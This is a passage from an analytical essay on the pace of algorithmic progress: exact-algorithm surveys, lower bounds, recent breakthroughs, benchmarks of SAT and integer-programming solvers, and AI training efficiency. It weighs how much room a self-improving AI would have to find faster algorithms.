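| Michael Shamos's method | n log n | 20 million | 0.02 seconds |
| Jay Kadane's method, 1982 | n | 1 million | 0.001 seconds |

Kadane's method goes through the list once. At each number, it records the largest sum of any run that ends there, which is either the number alone or the number plus the previous recorded sum. For the list above, the recorded sums are 3, −2, 4, 3 and 5, and the largest, 5, is the answer.

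The total speed-up at this size is a trillion-fold. In a talk summarised by Gill (2024) in *CCC @ AAAS*, Jayson Lynch, a member of Thompson's group, compared this with a gain of about 30,000-fold from hardware over three decades. Sherry and Thompson calculate the yearly rate over t years by taking the t-th root of the speed-up and subtracting 1. A trillion-fold speed-up over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019 is 93% a year. For a list of a thousand numbers, the speed-up is only a million-fold and the rate is 39%.

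These rates make progress look much smoother than it was. The whole gain came within about five years, and the growth rate cannot improve further because every method has to read the list.

### What the study found

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The results for the rest depended heavily on the input size, n. Sherry and Thompson compared these rates with hardware progress, using scores on a standard processor benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

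| Input size | Improvement of the median family per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Improvements in the median family outpace improvements in hardware only when n is about a trillion. An earlier draft, Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, divided the algorithms into 128 families and got almost the same shares (17%, 30% and 45%), so the results do not depend much on the grouping.

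An improvement rate of 1,000% a year means becoming 11 times faster every year, or about 10⁴² times faster over 40 years. Algorithm families achieved this by going from exponential to polynomial time. Matrix chain multiplication, for example, involves finding the order of multiplying a sequence of n matrices that requires the least computation. Trying every order takes exponential time, but by the early 1980s there was a method that takes about n log n steps.

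Such figures depend as much on how slow the first algorithm was as on the progress since. Nobody ever tried every order for a chain of a million matrices, so nobody actually saved the time that the calculation counts as saved. An AI improving its own code would start from the best algorithm people have, so it could not repeat the gain over brute force.

Sherry and Thompson also checked whether ignoring constant factors exaggerates progress. For 65% of the families, they worked out the actual number of steps in the first and last algorithms, mostly from published pseudocode. The speed-ups were nearly identical to the asymptotic ones. They caution that the remaining families may be different, because complicated algorithms, such as fast matrix multiplication, are more likely to have large constants and their steps are harder to count.

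### What the study leaves out

The study covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct or optimal answer. It excludes heuristics, which usually find good answers but do not guarantee them, as well as approximation algorithms, quantum algorithms and speed-ups from spreading the same work over several processors. Sherry and Thompson do not say how they treated randomised algorithms. A later survey of the same problems, *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), explicitly excludes them.

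The group of families with little or no improvement includes some that have reached a proved optimum, some that have received little attention, and some that are still intractable. Sherry and Thompson count a reduction from one exponential running time to a lower one as zero improvement, reasoning that large instances remain impossible to solve. By this rule, all the progress on 3-SAT from 1.618ⁿ to 1.307ⁿ counts as zero. The rule makes sense when n is a million, but for 100 variables the same progress reduced the number of steps by a factor of about two billion.

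*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Thompson's group, looks at approximation separately. Approximation had significantly improved the running time for only about 20% of the 118 problems examined. Between a quarter and a third of the problems that take more than polynomial time to solve exactly have polynomial-time approximations. For 85–90% of all problems, however, approximation brings no noticeable speed-up at the input sizes and error levels tested. These figures cover only methods with a proved guarantee, so they too leave out most of what people use on hard problems in practice.

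### The slowdown after the 1970s

Progress on exact algorithms peaked in the 1970s, when researchers found the first algorithm for 23 of the families and improved the algorithms for about a third of the families already known. Both rates fell afterwards. According to *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021), a master's thesis that Thompson supervised, algorithms improved for only 7% of families in the 2010s.

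Sherry and Thompson offer several possible explanations. Some algorithms may already have been optimal. Researchers may have found the easy improvements first, leaving ones that are harder to find or worth less. Approximation may also have drawn researchers away from exact methods, though Sherry and Thompson note that researchers may instead have turned to approximation because exact methods had stopped improving.

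The later surveys suggest that researchers' attention did move. Li and colleagues report that progress on parallel algorithms, which divide the work among many processors, peaked in the 1980s, while approximation algorithms were still gaining ground. In his thesis, summarised on the group's website Algorithm Wiki, Damian Tontici found that since the 1980s more problems have had improvements in parallel algorithms than in sequential ones. These findings do not explain why researchers moved, but they mean that the slowdown in exact sequential algorithms does not extend to algorithms as a whole.

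### Comparing the families with their limits

Liu tested the first explanation by looking up the best lower bound for each of the 113 families. For 64%, the lower bound matched the best known algorithm, apart from constant factors. For another 15%, the gap was smaller than a factor of n. Liu concluded that the best known algorithms for more than three-quarters of the families are optimal or very close to it, and that the slowdown may therefore be a sign of success.

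This is the best general evidence for premise 2 of the 2011 argument, that people already have nearly the best possible algorithms for many basic procedures. But the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figure, for several reasons.

Liu counts NP-hard problems as optimal, on the assumption that they need exponential time. One of these is the travelling salesman problem, for which P ≠ NP alone does not imply an exponential limit. Of the 82 families with running times between linear and polynomial, 50 have matching bounds, and for 32 of these the limit is just the time it takes to read the input. Those 50 are 44% of all the families, which may be why Li and colleagues, citing a later version of the work, put the optimal share at "around half". Lynch's 2024 talk still gave 65%.

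A gap smaller than a factor of n can also be large. If the best algorithm takes n^1.5 steps and the limit is n, an algorithm that reached the limit would take 1,000 times fewer steps on an input of a million items. Under Liu's classification, that family still counts as nearly optimal.

Liu's list includes several of the LessWrong commenter's examples. For greatest common divisors, linear programming and determinants, the only limit Liu gives is the time needed to read the input, so the survey does not establish that the algorithms for any of these three problems are optimal. For greatest common divisors, however, the earlier evidence leaves room for improvement by only a few logarithmic factors.

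Some of the limits were less secure than they looked. The limit for edit distance depended on the strong exponential time hypothesis, which the algorithms of October 2026 appear to refute, though a weaker assumption still supports the limit. Liu also lists a quadratic limit under the same hypothesis for maximum flow, the problem of sending as much as possible through a network whose links have limited capacities. Within a year, researchers published an algorithm for the standard problem that was much faster than quadratic. The listed limit probably came from a theorem about a harder variant.

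### Breakthroughs after long waits

Maximum flow is one of several problems on which progress resumed after decades with little or none. In the table below, n is the number of digits in problems about numbers. In problems about networks, n is the number of points and m is the number of links. The bounds for maximum flow and negative lengths omit a factor that depends on the size of the capacities or lengths.

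| Problem | Earlier bound | New bound | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a number is prime, with certainty | n^(c log log n), 1983 | about n¹², 2002 | 19 years |
| Multiplying whole numbers | n log n log log n, 1971 | n log n, 2019 | 48 years |
| Maximum flow | m^1.5 for sparse networks, 1998 | m to a power approaching 1, 2022 | 24 years |
| Shortest paths with negative lengths | m√n, 1989 | m(log n)⁸, 2022 | 33 years |
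| Shortest paths in directed networks, no negative lengths | m + n log n, 1984 | m(log n)^(2/3), 2025 | 41 years |

Researchers made some smaller advances during the waits. Martin Fürer came close to n log n for multiplication in 2007, and in the years just before 2022 several groups made partial progress on that year's two problems.

Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena devised the primality test. It uses the fact that when N is prime, every coefficient of (x + 1)^N except the first and last is divisible by N. For N = 3 the middle coefficients are 3 and 3, while for N = 4 they are 4, 6 and 4, and 6 is not divisible by 4. Computing all the coefficients would take far too long, so the test uses the remainders after dividing such polynomials by a much shorter one, and repeats this for enough variants to rule out every composite number. Later versions need only about n⁶ steps. The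 result changed almost nothing in practice, because people had been using fast randomised tests since the 1970s. In the standard one, a composite number passes each round with probability at most 1/4, so the chance that it passes 40 rounds is less than one in 10²⁴.

In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured a best possible growth rate for multiplication, which David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven's algorithm later reached. The published proof assumes numbers whose length in binary digits is itself a number with more than 10³⁸ digits, so the algorithm is an extreme example of a galactic algorithm, one that is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. If OpenAI's multiplication method of October 2026 is correct, the conjecture is false.

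The maximum flow algorithm of Li Chen, Rasmus Kyng and colleagues improves a flow many times, each time by sending a little more around a loop in the network. Finding each good loop from scratch would take at least about m steps, where m is the number of links. Their main advance is a data structure that keeps track of the changing network and finds each loop in far less time. For a million links, m^1.5 is 1,000 times m. But the new bound hides a factor that is large at practical sizes, and programs still use older methods.

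Aaron Bernstein, Danupon Nanongkai and Christian Wulff-Nilsen's 2022 algorithm for shortest paths with negative lengths has a similar problem. At a million points, (log n)⁸ is about 25 billion, while the √n factor it replaces is 1,000. With equal constants, the new method would be faster only above about 10³² points. Other researchers removed most of the logarithmic factors within a year. Both 2022 algorithms make random choices, so a survey that excluded randomised methods would have missed their original versions.

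### The sorting barrier

The 2025 result shows most clearly how people can mistake a feature of an algorithm for a limit on a problem. Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 method for finding the shortest routes from one starting point repeatedly takes the nearest unprocessed point and checks the links leading out of it. It therefore sorts the points by distance, and sorting by comparisons takes about n log n steps. If the task includes listing the points in that order, no algorithm can avoid the sorting.

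But finding the distances alone does not require sorting. Gholami and Hajiaghayi (2026) point out in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* that if every point is linked only to the start, each distance is the length of a single link. Putting the distances in order would still mean sorting an arbitrary list.

*Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents the first method for directed networks that takes advantage of this. It splits the network into parts by distance and avoids fully sorting the points within each part. For a billion points and a similar number of links, it would be faster than Dijkstra's method by a factor of (log n)^(1/3), or about 3, if the two methods had equal constant factors.

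In *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025) compared Duan et al.'s new method with Dijkstra's on random networks, grids and US road maps. Dijkstra's method was generally three to four times faster. On a random network of about 34 million points, it took 22 seconds and the new method took 84. They estimate that the new method would be faster only on networks with vastly more than 10⁶⁷ points. While writing the program, they also found a small flaw in the published algorithm, which its inventors confirmed and which was easy to repair.

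This is the opposite of what Sherry and Thompson found when they checked the constants, but the two results are compatible. Kadane's method is shorter than the brute-force method it replaced, and many of the improvements of the 1970s were similarly simple. The recent breakthroughs are long and complicated, and Sherry and Thompson warned that their check might miss algorithms of that kind.

The first better bound for directed networks in 41 years was quickly followed by several more. *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) lowered the growth rate again in February, but with equal constants its bound is smaller than the previous one only when n has at least hundreds of digits. *Improved Bounds for Directed SSSP in Sparse and Intermediate-Density Graphs* (2026) made another small improvement in November. For undirected networks, where every link works both ways, Gholami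 and Hajiaghayi claim an average of about m + n log log log n steps in an unreviewed preprint from the same month. For a billion points, log log log n is about 2.3, so this is close to the time it takes to read the input. At that size, with three links per point and ignoring constants, the claimed bound improves on that of Dijkstra's method by a factor of about 6, and no algorithm could improve on Dijkstra's bound by more than a factor of 11.

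### Whether a stall is evidence of a limit

We would expect a long stall if an algorithm is optimal, but long stalls are also common when it is not. Suppose that half of all families have reached their limits, and that the 7% of families that improved in the 2010s all came from the other half. A family that can still improve then has about a 14% chance of doing so in any decade, and about a 55% chance of going 40 years without an improvement. On these assumptions, a 40-year stall raises the probability that a family has reached its limit only from 50% to about 65%.

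A lack of progress is even weaker evidence of a limit when few researchers have tried to make any. Rome and colleagues found that nearly 80% of families had never improved on the memory use of their first algorithm, but only 14% of the papers that introduced new algorithms analysed memory. They expect progress in ten families once researchers work on memory use. Most of the others have little left to gain, since more than 80% of all families already need no more extra memory than the size of the input.

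Long stalls are better evidence that little practical speed is left to gain. None of the five breakthroughs in the table made everyday programs noticeably faster, and there was never much to gain for multiplication or for shortest paths without negative lengths. However, the list is selective, because theorists remember these results for settling famous questions, not because anyone needed the speed. A programmer who made an important routine ten times faster without changing its growth rate would not appear in any of these surveys.

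The record is most discouraging for an AI that needs better algorithms on demand. Between 1940 and 2019, a family whose best algorithm took n³ steps had on average a 1.55% chance per year of reaching n², and one at n² had a 0.5% chance per year of reaching n. If those chances stayed constant, the average waits would be about 65 and 200 years. These rates reflect the work of human researchers whose attention was spread over many problems, so a system that could try far more ideas might wait much less. But it could not have predicted from the published history which bound was about to be improved. In 2024, Dijkstra's bound for directed networks and the n log n limit on sorting by comparisons had both stood for 40 years, but only the sorting limit had been proven, and Dijkstra's bound was beaten the following year.

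## Old and new solvers run on the same problems

People usually tackle NP-hard problems with solvers, which are programs for a general type of problem such as satisfiability or integer programming. Surveys of published algorithms leave out most of this software, whose developers care more about speed on real instances than about the worst case. If the old versions still run, researchers can time solvers from different decades on the same computer and the same instances.

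Any speed-up comes from the software when the machine is the same, and from the hardware when the program is the same. Researchers usually average the speed-ups with a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few extreme cases. For speed-ups of 1, 10 and 100, the geometric mean is 10, while the ordinary average is 37.

The hard part is deciding how to count instances that the old solver never finishes. Leaving them out ignores the largest gains, while treating them as finished at the time limit makes the result depend on that limit. Developers also tune new solvers on public collections of instances, which gives those solvers an advantage when they are tested on the same collections.

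### Clause learning

A solver can become faster on every instance anyone needs while its worst case stays exponential. Clause learning, the technique behind most modern satisfiability solvers, is a good example. Suppose a large formula includes these four clauses:

- not x or not y or z
- not y or not z
- y or z
- not x or y or not z

The older method, backtracking search, sets variables one at a time and follows the consequences. Suppose it makes x true, then sets u and v, which appear only in other clauses, and then makes y true. The first clause forces z to be true, and the second clause fails. The program goes back and makes y false. Now the third clause forces z to be true, and the fourth fails. So x can't be true, but the program changes v next and tries y both ways again. It fails twice for each of the four settings of u and v. With 30 such variables between x and y, it could repeat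 the same two failures about a billion times.

A clause-learning solver traces the cause of the first failure. The second clause failed because y and z were both true, and z was true because x and y were. The solver therefore adds a new clause, "not x or not y", and undoes every choice after x, including u and v, which had nothing to do with the failure. The new clause makes y false, the third clause makes z true, and the fourth fails. This time the cause is x alone, so after two failures instead of eight, the solver adds the clause "not x" and never sets x to true again.

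In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran several of Donald Knuth's solvers on 200 instances, with a limit of 15 minutes per instance. On a 2019 computer, his basic backtracking solver finished 4 and his clause-learning solver finished 98. Knuth wrote both in the same style, so most of the difference probably comes from the method.

Some formulas stay hard for basic clause-learning solvers, which can only find a kind of logical proof called resolution. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole, so no amount of tuning will let these solvers handle large versions of the problem. A program that can add up constraints solves it quickly, because the sum shows that n holes hold at most n pigeons. Like the lower bound on sorting by comparisons, Haken's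 limit applies only to one kind of method.

Progress also varies greatly between individual formulas. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reproduces timings that the solver developer João Marques-Silva chose to illustrate fast progress. One formula took more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, though it is unclear how much of the speedup came from better hardware. None of the solvers he listed from 1994 to 2008 solved another formula, derived from a circuit called c6288.

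### Cutting planes and presolving

Integer programming is linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses to build. A solver first ignores this requirement and solves the easier linear program, which gives a bound on the best possible total. If the answer includes 2.5 warehouses, the solver splits the problem into one branch with at most 2 and another with at least 3, and repeats the process in each. It drops any branch whose bound is no better than the best solution found so far. This method, called branch and bound, can produce exponentially many branches.

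Cutting planes reduce the number of branches. Suppose a company wants to carry out as many of three projects as possible, but any two of them conflict. Let x, y and z each be 1 if the corresponding project is chosen and 0 otherwise. The constraints are then x + y ≤ 1, y + z ≤ 1 and x + z ≤ 1. The linear program's best solution is half of each project, for a total of 1.5. Adding the three constraints gives 2(x + y + z) ≤ 3, so the total is at most 1.5, and because it must be a whole number, it is at most 1. The new constraint, x + y + z ≤ 1, is a cutting plane. It removes the fractional answer without removing any whole-number solution, and the linear program then gives the correct total of 1.

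With thirty separate groups of three such projects, the linear program's first bound is 45, while the true maximum is 30. A solver can prove this maximum without branching by adding thirty cutting planes. If it only branches, it needs more than 500 million branches, because branching on a project lowers the bound by only half a point.

Presolving simplifies the problem before the search starts. If x and y are non-negative whole numbers and 2x + 2y ≤ 7, then x + y is at most 3. If another constraint says that x is at least 3, then y must be 0, and the solver can remove y from the problem, which may fix other variables. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) point out in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that techniques support each other in this way, so nobody can say exactly how much each one contributes.

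In one example, an instance called bell5, old solvers needed about 687,000 branches and new ones need 915. The time fell from 411 seconds on an old computer to 0.03 seconds on a new one, a speed-up of 13,700 times. Better hardware accounts for a factor of only about 20. On another instance, mas76, the number of branches fell by little more than half, and the total speed-up was only 57 times.

### Linear and integer programming since 1988

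*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that better algorithms made linear programming about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, in Bixby's tests of CPLEX, a commercial solver he helped to create. Better machines contributed a further factor of about 1,600. Bixby says that many people were "totally wrong" to think, by the mid-1980s, that linear programming software had matured and that the simplex algorithm was unlikely to improve much more.

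The algorithms with the best worst-case bounds have not always performed best in practice. The ellipsoid method of 1979 was the first with a polynomial bound for linear programming, but according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no version of it ever performed well. The dual simplex method worked extremely well, though it has no such guarantee. Narendra Karmarkar's polynomial-time algorithm of 1984, however, led to the barrier methods that now often perform best on large problems.

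For integer programming, Bixby ran twelve CPLEX versions, released from 1991 to 2007, on identical machines, using 1,892 real-world models. He multiplied the average speed-ups from each version to the next, which gave a factor of more than 29,000. The largest single step, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when the developers added cutting planes and other ideas published over the previous thirty years. Researchers had shown in the 1980s that some of these ideas worked on real problems, but commercial solvers had barely used them.

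Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the first and last of these versions directly, on 1,734 models, and found an average speed-up of only 68, compared with Bixby's 29,000. Multiplying Bixby's averages would have given the same answer as a direct comparison if he had used the same models at every step. But each step included only models that at least one of the two versions could solve, so the set kept changing. Lodi's figure is probably too low, since the 1991 version solved only 15% of the models in about eight hours and nobody knows how long it would have taken on the rest. The 2007 version solved 67%. No single number can describe the speed-up when most of the progress consists of solving models that were previously out of reach.

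*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Bixby, who designed the benchmark and did the analysis, also had a commercial reason to show large gains, because he headed the solver company Gurobi. It adds that the time limit made the early solvers look better than they were, which understated the gains.

Koch and colleagues handled unfinished instances more carefully. They ran solvers from 2000–2003 and from 2017–2020 on the same modern computer, and took the fastest solver from each generation for each instance. They calculated speed-ups only for instances that both generations solved within 24 hours, and reported the others separately. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

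| Problem and period | Speed-up from software | Speed-up from hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 |
| Integer, 1991–2007, version by version | 29,000 | not given |
| Integer, 1991–2007, first against last | 68 | not given |
| Linear, 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 |
| Integer, 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 |

The average for integer programming covers only 105 of 339 instances. In the newest collection, MIPLIB 2017, no old solver could finish 149 of the 240 instances within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149. Koch and colleagues show how easily someone could use the unfinished runs to report a more impressive speed-up. Counting each unfinished run as if it took exactly the time limit gives a speed-up of 37 with a limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of 24 hours. Adding a penalty for timeouts, as some benchmarks do, gives more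 than 8,000.

Other choices favour the new solvers. Developers had tuned them on these collections, and Koch and colleagues left out instances that the new solvers couldn't finish in six hours. One of the four researchers also works for a company that sells a solver. These biases could have inflated the factor of 50, but they are unlikely to explain why so many instances took the old solvers more than a day and the new ones a couple of minutes.

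### New software on old computers

Fichte and colleagues set up a contest between two teams of three satisfiability solvers. One team consisted of solvers from 2016–2019 running on a 1999 computer, and the other of solvers from 1996–2003 running on a 2019 computer. The table shows the range and average of how many of the 200 instances each team's solvers finished.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
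|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 37–73 (average 53) | 71–93 (average 80) |
| New solvers | 77–106 (average 94) | 188–195 (average 191) |

The new software did slightly better on average. But both teams solved 124 instances if we count every instance that at least one of a team's three solvers finished. Software and hardware improvements over twenty years therefore helped about equally.

Using new solvers on the new computer improved results far more than the separate gains suggest, partly because programmers write solvers for the machines they have. The solver that won a major competition in 2019 did worst of the three new solvers on the old computer. Grasp, a solver from 1996, hardly benefited from the new computer, solving 76 instances instead of 73.

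The choice of instances biases the comparison in both directions. The instances come from competitions in 2009 and 2012, so only the developers of the new solvers could tune for them. But Fichte and colleagues left out many recent instances that were too large for the old computer, and new solvers probably have their greatest advantage on those.

Chess programs show a similar pattern. Their strength is measured in Elo points, and a program with a 200-point lead is expected to score about 76% against its opponent. Grace found that the best programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades and that hardware accounted for roughly half of this, though the estimates are noisy. On equal hardware, the best program of 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best of 2006. When one rating organisation switched in 2008 to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, the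 average program gained 120 points.

In 2020 Michael Hippke estimated that Stockfish, a modern chess program, would play about as well on a 1994 desktop computer as Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Better algorithms thus made up for a huge difference in hardware, even though chess on an n-by-n board provably takes exponential time.

### The same algorithm in faster code

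Software can also get much faster without a new algorithm. In 2020 Charles Leiserson and colleagues published an example in which several programs multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices by the textbook method, all performing the same 137 billion additions and multiplications. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) gives timings from a teaching version of the example.

| Version | Time in seconds | Speed-up over Python |
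|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 18 |
| C with the loops reordered | 178 | 118 |
| The same, with compiler optimisation | 55 | 385 |

The first steps replace Python, which interprets each instruction as the program runs, with languages that translate the program into machine code. Reordering the loops helps because a computer fetches neighbouring numbers from memory together. The program originally reads one matrix down its columns, using only one number from each fetch, but after the reordering it reads along the rows and uses them all.

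The last version in the table achieves only 0.3% of the computer's maximum speed. Leiserson and colleagues then divided the work among the processor's cores, split the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in fast memory, and used instructions that handle several numbers at once. Their final version ran in 0.41 seconds, more than 60,000 times faster than their Python version.

This is far more than the factor of about 1,000 between n³ and OpenAI's claimed limit of n^2.25 for matrices with 10,000 rows. But constant-factor gains are limited too. The final version runs at about 40% of the computer's maximum speed, so the same method could run at most 2.5 times faster on that machine.

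The starting point was also unusually slow. Scientific programs and AI systems already use carefully tuned libraries for matrix products, so an AI would have to look for slow code in routines that nobody has had a reason to tune.

### Are the gains shrinking?

Progress in linear programming slowed sharply. The 3,300-fold gain from 1988 to 2004 works out to about 66% a year, and the ninefold gain from 2001 to 2020 to about 12%. In 2012 Bixby wrote that the standard algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004.

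The slowdown is less clear for integer programming. Koch and colleagues cite tests in which CPLEX became about 12 times faster on average between its 1997 and 2002 versions, then 4.7 times faster between 2002 and 2012. That is about 64% and 17% a year, but the first period includes the exceptional jump of 1998. Bixby measured a 16-fold gain for Gurobi in the three years after its first release in 2009. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) reports an estimated total speed-up of 780,000 times between 1991 and 2015. If that estimate extends Bixby's, the gain from 2012 to 2015 was less than a factor of two.

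Koch and colleagues expect diminishing returns, because each new idea helps a smaller share of instances. They also report that every release of the major solvers still brings significant algorithmic improvements. Over the whole period they studied, speed rose by an average of 22% a year, which would double it every three and a half years.

In tests by Fichte and colleagues, a satisfiability solver from 2003 finished 93 of 200 instances on the 2019 computer, one from 2008 finished 178, and the best one from 2019 finished 195. The small gain after 2008 may not mean that progress slowed, since the 2008 solver left only 22 instances unfinished. The annual competitions don't settle the question either, because the organisers keep changing the instances and sometimes the computers.

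The main recent change in linear programming is the use of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used them. The reason was that solvers work with matrices that are almost entirely zeros, while GPUs work best on matrices with few zeros. In 2021 David Applegate and colleagues published a method that does little more than repeatedly multiply a matrix by a vector, which GPUs can do quickly even when most of the matrix's entries are zero.

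The linear program zib03 has 29 million variables, and no solver could handle it when researchers released it in 2008. The first solution, in 2009, took 139 days, and by 2021 a large computer needed 16.5 hours. In 2023 Haihao Lu and colleagues reported solving it in about 15 minutes on a GPU. Their solution is less precise than those from the usual methods, and it is not the exact corner solution that integer programming solvers rely on. Because the hardware also changed, these times do not show how much of the speedup came from software.

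Two recent reviews suggest that solver development is still active. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes progress in integer programming as ongoing and cumulative, with no single technique responsible. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that solvers first released since 2019, mostly by Chinese companies, already rank among the best in public benchmarks, and lists GPUs, parallel computing and AI methods as the main new directions. But these benchmarks compare current solvers with each other, so they give little indication of how much faster the best ones have become since 2020.

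### Why software and hardware improve at similar rates

Grace collected evidence from satisfiability, games, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. In many of these areas, software contributed 50–100% as much progress as hardware. If gains are counted in doublings, as seems natural, then when hardware became 1,000 times faster, better algorithms added a further speedup of about 30 to 1,000 times. By the same measure, the figures from Koch and colleagues put software's contribution at 73% of hardware's for linear programming and 131% for integer programming.

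The evidence behind Grace's range varies in quality. The best comes from 189 satisfiability problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, on similar computers. The fastest solving time fell by 35% in two years on average, a speed-up of about 24% a year. Times fell faster on problems that had taken more than 100 seconds than on those that had taken less than one. The physics examples are much weaker evidence, because they come from a report that argued for more spending on simulations and were probably chosen to support that case. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats Grace's range with the label "low confidence".

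The economist Robin Hanson, who saw a draft of Grace's report, found the similarity puzzling. He pointed out on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that large companies develop hardware through closely coordinated research, while many small groups develop algorithms by watching and copying each other. He considered several shared causes, such as better programming tools, and thought the most plausible was hardware itself. People may always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need faster computers to try them. He later added that they may also know of algorithms that are only better on problems too large for the computers of the time.

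Hanson drew two testable predictions from this theory. Algorithms that take one step at a time should improve more slowly once individual processors stop getting much faster, while parallel algorithms should keep improving. If hardware progress slows overall, progress on algorithms should slow too. He also inferred that self-improving algorithms would then be less likely to make huge gains.

Linear programming partly fits the theory. Its standard algorithms stalled after 2004, about when processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly, and barrier methods, which can use many cores, have since overtaken the simplex algorithm on many large problems. Integer programming fits less well, since Koch and colleagues wrote in 2022 that speed-ups from hardware had mostly ended while the solvers were "still going strong".

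The 1998 jump is also hard to explain by hardware alone, because some of the ideas behind it had already worked on 1980s computers. For a decade or more, users could have had much faster software on the machines they already owned.

Part of the similarity may also come from the choice of problems. Grace could measure progress only on problems with benchmarks and records, and people keep those for problems where speed matters and progress is visible. Sherry and Thompson's broader survey found much more uneven progress. An average from a few well-studied areas, even one that matches hardware progress, is therefore a poor forecast for any particular algorithm an AI might try to speed up.

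## Gains in the efficiency of training AI models

An AI that wanted to improve itself would have a strong reason to make training more efficient, since training its successor could take months on the largest computers available. Training programs use matrix multiplication and, in transformers, exact attention, both of which have claimed or conjectured limits. But those limits apply only to programs that perform these calculations, and a different program might produce an equally good model while skipping most of them.

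### A task without an exact specification

The lower bound for sorting depends on each list having exactly one correct order. Training has no single correct result, because many different networks could do what developers want, such as predicting text well or writing working code. Developers compare these networks by their test scores. Theorists have proved limits on learning some precisely defined patterns, but nobody has proved a useful limit on how little computation could train a capable model.

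Even with a precise target, the minimum amount of computation depends on what the program contains at the start. A program that already contained the finished network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) could "train" the network by copying them out. Any program must at least write out the parameters, which takes about a trillion steps for a network with a trillion parameters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which is 100 trillion times as many.

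### The floor on prediction error

One number in the study of training does look like a limit. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, language models learn by predicting the next token in a text. Their loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08.

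Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters (N) and training tokens (D). In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted this scaling law, named after their model Chinchilla:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, leaving 1.69. This irreducible loss represents the unpredictability of the text itself and is equivalent to choosing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens. The value comes from fitting a curve, not from a proof, and it varies with the text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists other fits between 1.68 and 2.01 and uses 1.9 for its own data.

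The irreducible loss limits how accurate a model's predictions can become, but not how little computation it needs to reach a given accuracy. For example, the best possible prediction for a fair coin flip is 50% heads and 50% tails. A one-line program can give this prediction immediately, while a network might need a month of training to learn it. Gundlach and colleagues found an irreducible loss close to 1.9 for both an old and a new type of network, although the old type needs far more computation to reach the same loss. The irreducible loss also does not set a limit on ability, because models learn many of their skills in post-training, later phases that reward good answers instead of accurate predictions.

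### Measuring training efficiency

Researchers have no theoretical limit to compare with, so they compare generations of software with each other. They choose a score and measure how much computation each generation needs to train a model that reaches it. If new software needs a tenth as much as old software, training efficiency has risen tenfold.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown measured the computation needed to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, which set a record for recognising objects in photographs in 2012. By 2019 developers needed 44 times less, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

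*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes a later analysis of image recognition in which the estimated halving time for computation varied about tenfold depending on the score. It also points out that people often confuse how much less computation new software needs to match an old model with how much more computation old software would need to match a new one. The two figures are the same only if the new software's advantage is the same at every scale.

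### From 1.6 to 60 times a year

The standard estimate for language models has been that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The method assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for the resulting bias could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

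Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different approach. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on which a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each containing four models of different sizes built with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of better software was worth as much as multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

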